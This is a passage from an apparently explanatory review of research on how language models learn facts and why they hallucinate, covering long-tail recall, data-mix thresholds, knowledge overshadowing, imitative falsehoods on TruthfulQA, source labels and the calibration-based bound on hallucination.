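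These results make the forecast of 10^18 parameters look too pessimistic about storage, but recalling long-tail facts remains a problem. Calderon and colleagues also set a strict standard for recall, requiring a model to answer all four questions correctly. Every fact came from Wikipedia, where even the obscure subjects had their own articles, so the storage figures may be lower for people and events that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

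### Varied wording makes facts retrievable

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) produced models that stored facts but could not recall them. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a date and city of birth, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. A program turned each set of facts into a short biography, choosing from about 50 sentence templates for each kind of fact. Since the people are imaginary, a model can learn about them only from these biographies.

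Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models on the biographies of 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on questions about the other half. A model trained on one biography per person, with the facts always in the same order, memorised the text almost perfectly. Given the start of a biography, it predicted the first token of each fact correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Its best result was 33%, on dates of birth, which always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained with 1,350 passes through the data, also failed.

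Changing the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person in the pretraining text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same wording, in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording, in different orders | 96.6% |

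To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the numbers that the network computes as it reads a biography. They trained a simple classifier to predict a person's employer from those numbers. When each person had only one fixed biography in the training text, the classifier was correct about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, as if being born on 2 October 1996 and studying at MIT implied working at Meta. A question about the employer supplies only the person's name, so the model couldn't use this link to answer it.

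With five varied biographies per person, the classifier almost always predicted the facts correctly before the biography had stated any of them. When the wording and the order of the facts keep changing, the name is the only reliable clue to the employer, so the model learns to connect the two directly.

A model doesn't need varied text about everyone. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 invented people, whom they called celebrities, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though each still had only one biography. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect. The model apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to store facts under a person's name, but only because those biographies resembled everyone else's.

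Including questions and answers in the pretraining text also helped. When the text included them for half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one fixed biography.

This is good causal evidence, because the facts and the training settings stayed the same while the text varied. It is less clear how much varied wording matters for a model trained on the web. Web text covers many celebrities, so a large model should rarely fail as badly as one trained on one biography per person. But Calderon and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in far larger models, and it was worst for obscure subjects, which probably have the least varied coverage. They did not count how many ways each fact was worded, so they could not test whether a lack of varied wording caused the problem.

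Earlier studies of frequency are hard to interpret because a famous person appears in more documents than an obscure one, and also in more kinds of sentence. When Kandpal and colleagues deleted documents, they removed both repetition and variety. Their experiment shows that the documents mattered, but it can't separate their effects.

### How knowledge and confident errors develop together

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the invented biographies to track a model throughout its training. They constantly varied the text and tested each person's facts in sentences the model had not seen for that person. By default, the model had 44 million parameters and the biographies covered 64,000 people.

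The model first learned how common each city, university and employer was. Its performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about particular people. It began to connect names with facts only after this plateau, whose length grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

During the plateau, the model was still developing the attention patterns it would need to look up a fact by name. These patterns determine what information the network takes from earlier tokens. Zucchet and colleagues confirmed their importance by training a new model with attention patterns copied from one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model had no plateau.

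Real text mentions some people far more often than others, so the researchers also tried uneven distributions. These shortened the plateau, because the model could use the people it saw most often to learn how to look up facts. But they slowed the rest of the learning, because the rare people came up less. If training was short or there were many people, the model knew more at the end with an uneven distribution. Training on a smaller group first and then on everyone worked better still. Frequently mentioned people can therefore help a model learn about rarely mentioned ones, as Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrities did, but the model learns about the rare people last if the proportions stay fixed throughout training.

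Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in its training text. During the plateau, the model's predictions for a new name reflected how common each answer was. Soon after the plateau, as the model began to learn about the people in its training text, it began to make overconfident errors about those it had never seen.

Confident guesses about unfamiliar people raise a model's average loss. Suppose there are 200 equally common universities. A model that knows nothing about a person does best by giving each university a probability of 0.005, for an average loss of 5.3. If it instead gives one university a probability of 0.5 without evidence and divides the rest equally, its average loss rises to about 6.0. Zucchet and colleagues found that the loss for unfamiliar people rose above the no-knowledge level in this way, so the model was treating their names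 as if it had stored facts about them.

The model was still less confident about people who were absent from its training text than about people who appeared in it, so its probabilities contained some information about which facts it had learned. This result comes from a controlled training experiment, but the training text consisted only of complete biographies, so it included no examples in which someone's university was unknown.

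The same work found evidence that fine-tuning on new facts causes forgetting. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on new people, its knowledge of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, which suggests that the new facts disrupted the stored facts themselves. Fine-tuning on people the model had seen only rarely in pretraining did not cause this rapid loss, and the model's accuracy on those people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

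### When a rare subject falls below the threshold

The models in these experiments trained only on the biographies. Real pretraining text is a mixture, and the parts densest in facts can be tiny. Wikipedia, for example, makes up less than 0.1% of the tokens in OLMo 2's training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) therefore mixed invented biographies with ordinary web text and varied the biographies' share of the total.

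Accuracy jumped once biographies made up a large enough share of the training text. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, learned almost nothing when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but its accuracy was about 80% when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters and a smaller set of biographies improved more gradually after passing its threshold, with accuracy of 0.8% at a share of 25%, 7.3% at 30% and 58.1% at 45%. Making the model larger while holding the share constant produced a similar jump.

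Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, Gu and colleagues' smaller model still had close to zero accuracy after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li's somewhat larger model, trained only on biographies, had memorised 100,000 of them after 540 passes.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing a model to someone packing a knapsack. A model has a limited capacity for information, and training lowers the loss most by filling that capacity with the information that reduces the loss most per bit. Allen-Zhu and Li, whom Gu and colleagues cite, measured this capacity at about two bits per parameter.

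The argument starts from an ordinary scaling law, by which the lowest possible loss on the web text falls as the model's capacity M grows:

loss = C + A/M^α

Here C, A and α are constants, and this α is unrelated to the exponent in Zipf's law. Differentiating the formula shows that one more bit spent on web text lowers the loss by about αA/M^(α+1). A bit spent on storing a fact lowers the loss in proportion to f, the frequency with which the fact comes up in the training text. If such facts make up only a small part of the text, storing one is worthwhile only when f is greater than αA/M^(α+1). The threshold frequency is therefore

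f* ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

This explains why extra training barely helps. It includes more biographies but also more web text, so the biographies' share of the text and the value of storing them stay the same.

To check the formula, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies, and looked for the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. The predicted exponent, α + 1, was 1.28, and the measured one was 1.15. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

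The jumps and the exponent come from controlled training experiments, but the evidence for real facts is correlational. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models on PopQA and found that larger models reached 60% accuracy on less popular subjects, roughly as a power law would predict. They expect the jumps to be less abrupt in natural text, because its facts differ in difficulty as well as frequency. A large model might learn only the easier parts of Wikipedia rather than all of it at once.

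### More wordings or more facts

Diversity in training data can mean different wordings of the same fact, which help a model recall it, or additional facts, which compete for the model's capacity. Saying that diverse data make models more factual can therefore be misleading. In Gu and colleagues' formula, every wording of a fact counts towards its frequency f. A training text with room for a million sentences about people could contain 10,000 facts worded 100 ways each or a million facts stated once each. The second text covers more facts, but each appears one hundredth as often and may fall below the frequency threshold.

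Gu and colleagues showed this by removing facts from the training text. They again used the model with 410 million parameters and kept the biographies at 20% of the text. With all 1.28 million biographies, the model's accuracy was 0.4%, the same as guessing. When they kept a random 720,000 and repeated those more often to fill the same 20%, accuracy rose to 39.8%. With 800,000 biographies, it was only 1.2%. Keeping the full set and raising its share to 30% left the model's knowledge of the biographies near zero and lowered its average score on five general tests by about two percentage points.

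They found a similar effect with real text. They collected Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people, with ten paraphrases of each, and continued training a model on a mixture that was 10% biographies. The model learned slowly, despite the varied wording. When they removed half of the people from the data, it learned four times as many facts. Restating each person's name, date of birth and occupation in one compact line also helped. Adding lines that amounted to 30% of the length of the original biographies, while keeping the biographies' total share of the mixture unchanged, led the model to learn 20 times as many facts. A compact line is shorter than a full paraphrase, so the same amount of text can repeat each fact more often.

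This means that, at least for a small model, rewriting important but rarely stated facts should help more than adding ever more obscure ones. But the model can't learn facts that its developers remove from the training text. The best choice also depends on the model's size, since a larger model may have room for facts that a smaller one would fail to learn.

Repetition is hard to separate from new information in real text. Smith and colleagues, who fitted a joint law of model size and topic frequency, used the number of scholarly works on a topic to estimate how much a model had read about it. They point out that this number reflects both repetition and new information, because further papers on a topic usually add new facts instead of repeating old ones. A model can therefore read a lot about a subject and still see most of the individual facts only a few times. Facts that occur exactly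 once have neither repetition nor variety. Their share, called the singleton rate, is central to Kalai and colleagues' proof that base models make errors.

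## How does biased training text lead to false statements?

A model easily misses a fact that appears only once in its training text. It can also learn a fact but still state something else that appears far more often in the text. This is an effect of source bias, which here means that the training data over-represent some texts and claims, so the model favours them. The over-represented text may repeat a popular error, or it may be entirely true but lopsided. Researchers who study search engines also use "source bias" to describe retrieval systems that rank machine-written text above human-written text.

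### Common associations displace rarer ones

When asked to name a very famous African researcher in machine learning, the language model Qwen answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* that "machine learning" pulled the model towards Bengio so strongly that "African" had almost no effect. They call this knowledge overshadowing.

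To study it, they wrote groups of training sentences that share most of their wording. In one group, five invented events had the location Dubai and a sixth had the location Istanbul. A model that answers "Dubai" when asked about the sixth event has let the common answer overshadow the rare one. The measure of overshadowing is

R = HR / RR

where HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer prompts, and RR is how often it gives that answer to the prompts where it is right. If a model says "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events, R is 0.5.

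The main experiment trained models from scratch on sentences made of randomly drawn tokens. Such sentences have no meaning outside the training text, so none of them could be false, and the researchers could set the proportions exactly. The common sentences outnumbered the rarer ones by ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of this ratio, P:

R(P) = α log(P/P꜀)

The constants α and P꜀ are fitted to the results. Multiplying the ratio by five always adds the same amount to R, so R rises as much between 2:1 and 10:1 as between 10:1 and 50:1. The formula must fail at the extremes, because it gives negative values below P꜀ and keeps rising at high ratios, where R cannot go far above 1 once a model has memorised the common sentences.

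R also rose with the logarithm of relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that sets it apart. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", Zhang and colleagues count seven tokens, of which only "singer" rules out politicians, so the relative length is 7. One model completed the sentence with Kim Jong Un. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about putting a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. It correctly put the cat's chance of being alive at zero when the question was short, but at 50% when a longer description of the box surrounded the word "dead".

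The constants from the random-token experiment predicted error rates in models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. That is impressively close, but the researchers had set the proportions in those sentences too. There is much less evidence from natural text, only a few questions put to OLMo, an open model whose training corpus, Dolma, is public. For example, when asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men.

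Overshadowing differs from the long-tail problem because it depends on how often one fact appears in the training text relative to another. A fact stated a thousand times is not rare, but a model can still replace it with one stated 100,000 times.

In these experiments, larger models showed more overshadowing. R rose with the logarithm of model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to larger models tending to compress their training text into more general patterns. It is doubtful how far the result applies to ordinary pretraining, because they trained their models to convergence on at most about 20 million tokens, whereas developers pretrain on trillions.

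The rarer fact often survives in the model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues showed this by changing only how a program chooses words. The program removes words from the prompt one at a time to find one that the model is neglecting. It then scores each candidate token y by comparing its probability under the full prompt X with its probability under the prompt X′ without that word:

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

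Suppose the model gives Bengio a probability of 0.4 with "African" in the prompt and 0.5 without it, and gives a Nigerian researcher 0.1 with it and 0.01 without it. Bengio scores −0.22 and the Nigerian researcher scores 2.30, so the program picks the Nigerian researcher. On overshadowed questions about when events took place, this method raised the accuracy of a small Llama 2 chat model from 41.4% to 65.0% with no further training.

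### Tracing an error to the words that trigger it

The overshadowing law describes how often errors occur, while Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the words in a prompt that cause a particular error. In one example, OLMo-7B had to complete a name beginning with "El" for a successful singer born in New York. Elvis Crespo fits, but the model also suggested singers born elsewhere. Adding that the singer never watched *The Lion King* made "Elton John" more likely, although this detail doesn't point to him. John wrote songs for the film, so his name and its title often appear together.

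Sun and colleagues measure such a link between a set of input tokens s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output | s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

The tokens in s must keep their order but need not be next to each other. If "Elton John" appears in 0.1% of outputs overall and in 5% of outputs when the input mentions *The Lion King*, then Ψ is the natural logarithm of 50, or about 3.9. A positive value means the input makes the output more likely.

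A false answer beats the true one when its associations with the prompt add up to more:

Σ Ψ(false answer, s) > Σ Ψ(true answer, s)

Suppose the original description gives Crespo a total of 2.5 and John a total of 2.0, so Crespo wins. The sentence about the film adds 3.9 to John's total, and John then wins by a wide margin. This sum assumes that the associations act independently and that the two answers are equally common overall. Sun and colleagues offer it as an intuition rather than a proof about real models.

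Their experiments test whether a few words can reproduce an error in other contexts. They took a prompt that had produced a false statement, made 512 variants by randomly replacing some of its tokens with similar ones, and searched for the tokens that most reliably brought the error back. In one case, they gave GPT-4o a link to a research paper and asked for a summary. GPT-4o summarised a different and much more famous paper, which introduced a training method called Adam. The tokens that triggered the error were fragments of the link, including the digits 1410. GPT-4o named the Adam paper again when a similar link followed random tokens or a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon.

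Sun and colleagues tested the triggers they found by keeping half of each prompt's tokens and replacing the rest. In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the triggers reproduced the false output 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% for the best standard method for finding influential words. For OLMo-7B, the rates were 42.5% and 27.5%.

Because OLMo's training text is public, Sun and colleagues could also look for the associations there. Among the documents containing each trigger, they computed the share that also contained the false output. This share correlated strongly (0.72) with how reliably the trigger reproduced the error. The correlation is consistent with the model having learned the pairing from the text, but they did not retrain OLMo on altered text to test whether breaking up a pairing would remove the error.

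Their analysis of training suggests why common pairings win. For a simplified transformer, they derive a limit on how strongly one association can change the model's weights at a training step. The limit is proportional to

(frequency of s) × |model's average probability of o after s − actual frequency of o after s|

An association that is off by 0.1 and appears in one text in a thousand can change the weights as much as one that is off by 1 and appears in one text in ten thousand. Training therefore corrects small errors about common phrases while large errors about rare ones persist.

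### Memory overrides the text in the prompt

The common association may also conflict with a document that the user supplies. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) created such conflicts deliberately in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They fine-tuned T5 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, with a retrieved passage for each. They then altered the passages for questions that the model answered correctly. According to one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. This answer is true, but it contradicts the passage, so it is an intrinsic hallucination. The same tendency produces false answers when the passage is up to date but the information the model learned in training is outdated.

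Longpre and colleagues measured this reliance on parametric knowledge with a memorisation ratio:

M = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of altered passages for which the model gives its original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gives the substituted one. If the model gives the original answer for 20 of 100 altered passages, the substituted answer for 50 and something else for 30, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or about 29%.

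The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the fine-tuning set, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in that set, and only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. So most of the overriding memories apparently came from fine-tuning, not pretraining. The ratio also rose with model size. For answers seen in fine-tuning, it went from under 15% in a T5 model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% in one with 11 billion. In the largest models, it rose even for answers absent from the fine-tuning set.

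Models fine-tuned on less relevant passages, which often lacked the answer, ignored altered passages more often. This is another case of source-reference divergence, because if the passage often doesn't contain the answer, training rewards the model for remembering it. When Longpre and colleagues added altered passages to the training set, with the substituted names as the correct answers, the ratio on the fine-tuning questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, though accuracy on the fine-tuning questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%.

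Ignoring the passage is sometimes reasonable. When a name replaced a date or number, making the passage nonsensical, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. The substitutions were also imperfect. People found the intended answer in 82% of altered passages of the kind used in the main test, compared with 91% of the originals.

Later systems that read several passages at once did much better. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found that one of them had a memorisation ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA when the retrieved passages usually contained the answer.

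Memory can also interfere with purely logical tasks. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-65B, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM a premise and a hypothesis and asked whether the first implied the second. Suppose the premise is "Google advertised on YouTube" and the hypothesis is "Google owns YouTube". The hypothesis is true, but the premise does not imply it.

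McKenna and colleagues replaced the original premises with random ones, so that the hypothesis almost never followed from the premise. The models were about twice as likely to say wrongly that it followed when they already took the hypothesis to be true. In this error, called attestation bias, a model answers based on whether it has seen the hypothesis before rather than whether it follows from the premise. The researchers also found a relative-frequency bias, in which models more readily accepted an inference from a rarer phrase to a more common one. This shortcut helps when a text moves from a specific term to a general one, such as from "sprinted" to "ran", but it misleads a model when the more common phrase does not follow.

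### Known facts that a model fails to use

Hu and colleagues added to this evidence in 2026 with 2,925 questions about similar scientists. Each question describes a scientist in terms that fit two candidates, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In their example, a physicist made major contributions to modern physics but did not formulate special relativity, and the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model might choose Einstein because "special relativity" nearly always appears with his name and the "not" is easy to overlook.

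They express the idea as a competition between a shortcut and the correct line of reasoning. In simplified form, the odds of a wrong answer are

P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≈ (πₛ / π\*) × (qₛ / q\*)

where πₛ and π\* are the frequencies with which the training text contains each pattern, and qₛ and q\* are the probabilities with which each pattern leads to its own answer. If the shortcut is ten times as common and equally decisive, the wrong answer is ten times as likely. This depends on a strong assumption, that the prompt itself doesn't shift the balance between the two patterns. Hu and colleagues accept that a model that has often seen both candidates discussed together may use the prompt to choose correctly.

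When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, the models' error rates ranged from 2.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% of the questions wrong, and six of the eight configurations made no errors. The models could compare two profiles almost perfectly when given them, but often failed to recall and compare the same facts from memory.

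Some errors occurred even when the model knew the relevant facts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to think only briefly, correctly answered separate questions about both candidates in 76.3% of cases, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of those cases. These mistakes made up 60.7% of its errors. More thinking reduced its overall error rate from 23.9% to 6.2%, and reasoning reduced DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be comparable with the others.

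Frequency alone doesn't explain these errors, because models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the more famous candidate. Hu and colleagues measured fame by the views, length and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. With more thinking, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the wrong scientist in 8.2% of questions where that scientist was more famous, and in 13.5% of the rest. Every other configuration showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the shortcut links a person to a particular award, institution or field. This is plausible, but they couldn't count such pairings in the training data because the models' developers don't publish it.

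A second set of 500 questions included the deciding information in the prompt. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to get there too. In another question, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and a model advised walking over without the trailer. Error rates on these questions were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. So even recent models sometimes follow a familiar association instead of the information in the prompt. These questions were written to provoke such errors, so the rates cannot show how common the errors are in ordinary use.

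### Models repeat popular falsehoods

In all the cases so far, the training text could have been entirely true. But much of the text on the web is not, and a model that predicts people's writing well will repeat their common misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these answers imitative falsehoods. A model gets multiplication problems wrong because it has not learned its training text well enough, so better learning should reduce those errors but increase imitative falsehoods.

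TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One asks what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. The researchers wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly. This left 437 questions, and the researchers then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

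An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. The researchers therefore also judged whether answers were informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both truthful and informative. GPT-3's results depended on its size:

| GPT-3 parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
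|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The finding that larger models were less truthful became well known, but much of the smaller models' truthfulness came from answers that conveyed nothing. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative, shown in the last column, rose at first as model size increased and then barely changed.

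The decline in truthfulness with model size might also have come from choosing questions that the largest GPT-3 model got wrong. Lin and colleagues thought imitation was a large part of the explanation, for several reasons. Truthfulness also fell with size in the open models GPT-Neo and GPT-J, from 43.6% to 26.8%, though nobody had used them to filter the questions. Rewording the questions changed little. And when the researchers edited one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, so the form of the questions was not confusing them. On the 380 unfiltered questions, however, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 model to 0.258 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, then rose slightly to 0.284 for the largest.

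Soon, larger models no longer always did worse. Lin and colleagues later added results showing that the largest models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI improved with size on the multiple-choice version. Some of these models had instructions or training designed to make them helpful and honest. Without its built-in instructions, Anthropic's model still got worse with size.

By January 2025, when Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) published *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the most capable models usually scored highest. Evans and colleagues thought Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human performance, though nobody had tested people on the new version. Even base models now seemed to improve with size, though they were less sure of this trend when base models wrote their own answers. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training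 had taught models a good deal about when not to repeat what people say.

### What a high TruthfulQA score shows

Evans and colleagues revised TruthfulQA because its multiple-choice version paired one correct answer with several incorrect ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. Since only one answer could be right, a model could rule out the paraphrases without knowing anything about the subject. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without seeing the questions. The revised version offers one correct and one incorrect answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the original, so Evans and colleagues doubted that models had been exploiting the paraphrases.

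In the revised version, the wording of the answers also gives clues to which ones are correct. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a simple classifier on six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and how many negative words it contains. Without seeing the questions, the classifier picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negation was the most useful feature, which makes sense because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often that something does not happen. The researchers released a reduced set of 476 questions for which the same features give almost no clue to the correct answer.

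They also cite a study in which a language model trained to choose between the answers, again without the questions, scored 83%. *BenchMarker* (2026) argues that this figure exaggerates the flaw, because a model can often infer the question from the answers and then use what it knows. After setting such cases aside, it found problematic shortcuts in only 6% of TruthfulQA's questions. More seriously, it found that 47% of the test's content is available online, so models may have read the questions along with the answers during training.

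Today's high scores are good evidence that models no longer repeat the best-known misconceptions by default. They are much weaker evidence about falsehoods that are common in some part of the training text but that no test covers. Plenty of web pages correct the misconception about cracking knuckles, but some errors are copied from one website to another without anyone correcting them.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

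A reader who knows where a claim comes from can discount it if the source is unreliable. Models usually train on text without source labels, but experiments suggest that they can use them.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, invented aliases for famous people and fine-tuned models on statements about who each alias stood for. Each statement began with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with the first tag agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, while those with the second conflicted with them. The researchers then trained the models on tagged statements about new aliases, without any questions and answers. In tests on these aliases, the models relied more on statements with the first tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which statements were right, so the models had learned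 from the first stage to absorb more from text that looked like a reliable source.

The tags in that experiment were perfectly consistent, unlike websites. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used real web addresses as labels. They put each document's address in front of it for most of pretraining, then finished with ordinary unlabelled text. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way needed a third less data to match a conventionally trained one. Users could also steer the finished model with an address. For example, an invented address that sounded like a quiz site improved its answers to common-knowledge questions. These tests measured general ability, so the improved scores do not show that the model learned to rely less on inaccurate sites.

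Labels can also protect useful facts from being crowded out. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in 2024, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their invented biographies with "junk", biographies of so many other people that the model could not usefully learn them. When junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the model stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without junk, even though it saw each useful biography 100 times. When every useful biography began with the same special token, the model stored about half as much as it did without junk. The model could learn that the token marked useful text, without being told, because only the labelled biographies kept recurring.

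A model may learn more from encyclopedias than from spam because their text is more predictable. But a site that publishes the same false claim on thousands of pages is also predictable. The training loss doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so the model can learn just as much from that site.

Duplicated text adds to this problem because it lets one source count many times. If 1,000 sites copy an article with a wrong date and 100 independent articles give the right one, training pushes the model towards the wrong date about as strongly as if 1,000 writers had each checked the date independently. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports a 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models trained without the duplicates copied text from their training data about a tenth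 as often, and needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy.

Repeating even a small part of the training text can make a model worse. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated 0.1% of the training text 100 times, so that it made up about a tenth of the tokens the model saw. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one half its size. The study did not measure how often models stated falsehoods, so the effect on hallucination is an inference. Removing duplicates has to be selective, because a model still needs to see rare facts repeated in different wordings.

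### What would remain without the bias?

Nobody has trained a large model on text free of all these biases, so the share of errors they cause is unknown. Removing false claims would address imitative falsehoods but not overshadowing, which Zhang and colleagues produced without any false text. Preventing overshadowing would require rival facts to appear about equally often, which they never do in natural text. The associations are also useful most of the time, such as the one between Elton John and the songs for *The Lion King*.

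Balanced text would also not help where a model has learned no strong association. In Sun and colleagues' terms, Ψ is then close to zero for both the true answer and competing answers, and small differences or chance determine what the model writes. This can happen even when every sentence in the training text is true. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, which looks like this kind of error, because a model that had learned one popular but wrong date should have kept repeating it.

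## Would a model trained only on true text still make things up?

Kalai and Vempala proved that a base model trained only on true text would still make things up, at least about facts that follow no pattern. These include what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch and when Adam Kalai was born, since reading a million other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out his. Inequalities such as 572 < 120,523 follow a rule that a model can learn and apply to numbers it has never seen, so there is no statistical reason for it to get them wrong.

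### The argument from calibration

Kalai and Vempala use the word "factoid" for a plausible piece of patternless information, whether true or false. They assume ideal conditions, in which the world never changes, each training document states at most one factoid, and every stated factoid is true. They also assume that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. For every lunch that someone ate, thousands of other combinations of person, date, dish and place never happened. Finally, they assume that the training text gives no clue about which unseen factoids are true, so each is equally likely to be true.

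The argument also assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala consider all the factoids it generates with a given probability z. If the model is calibrated, the average probability of these factoids in natural text is also z. This is a weak requirement, since a forecaster who gives the annual average every day meets it even though the forecasts are useless.

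Suppose that 30% of new sentences about lunches describe a lunch missing from the training text. A calibrated model must then give unseen lunches at least about 30% of its probability. It can't tell which of them took place, and almost none of them did, so nearly all of that 30% goes to lunches that never happened. With n training documents, the full result is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible hallucinations) − 7/√n

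and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. M is an estimate of the share of new statements whose fact the training text lacks. The last two terms are usually small. If there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact and a million documents, they come to less than 0.01 together.

Real facts usually have more of a pattern than this. Some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model could learn that habit. Kalai and Vempala allow for such patterns by letting an unseen factoid be up to r times as likely as the average one, which multiplies the third term by r. When people's lunches are very predictable, r is so large that the bound becomes useless.

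### Estimating what the text leaves out

Nobody can count the facts missing from a corpus, but a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 estimates how common they are. Suppose a corpus has ten sentences about birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are singletons, each giving the birthday of someone no other sentence mentions. If one sentence is removed at random, the remaining nine lack its birthday only if it was a singleton, which has a probability of 3/10. By the same reasoning, about 30% of new sentences from this source should give a birthday that the corpus doesn't contain.

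This Good-Turing estimate is very rough with ten sentences. With a million, there is a 99% probability that it falls within 0.6 percentage points of the true share, according to the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use.

The singleton rate therefore takes the place of M in the bound. Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors in the theorem concern birthdays that the text never mentions, and the singleton rate only estimates how often those come up. A common misreading is that models get the once-mentioned birthdays wrong.

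The supplement to the 2026 paper shows this with an algorithm that memorises every birthday in its training text, including those that appear only once (singletons), and guesses all dates with equal probability for anyone else. It never gets a singleton wrong, yet its error rate is very close to the singleton rate. Real models memorise less reliably, so their errors on rare facts add to those covered by the theorem. Gu and colleagues' models, for example, failed to learn biographies that made up too small a share of the training text, even after many repetitions.

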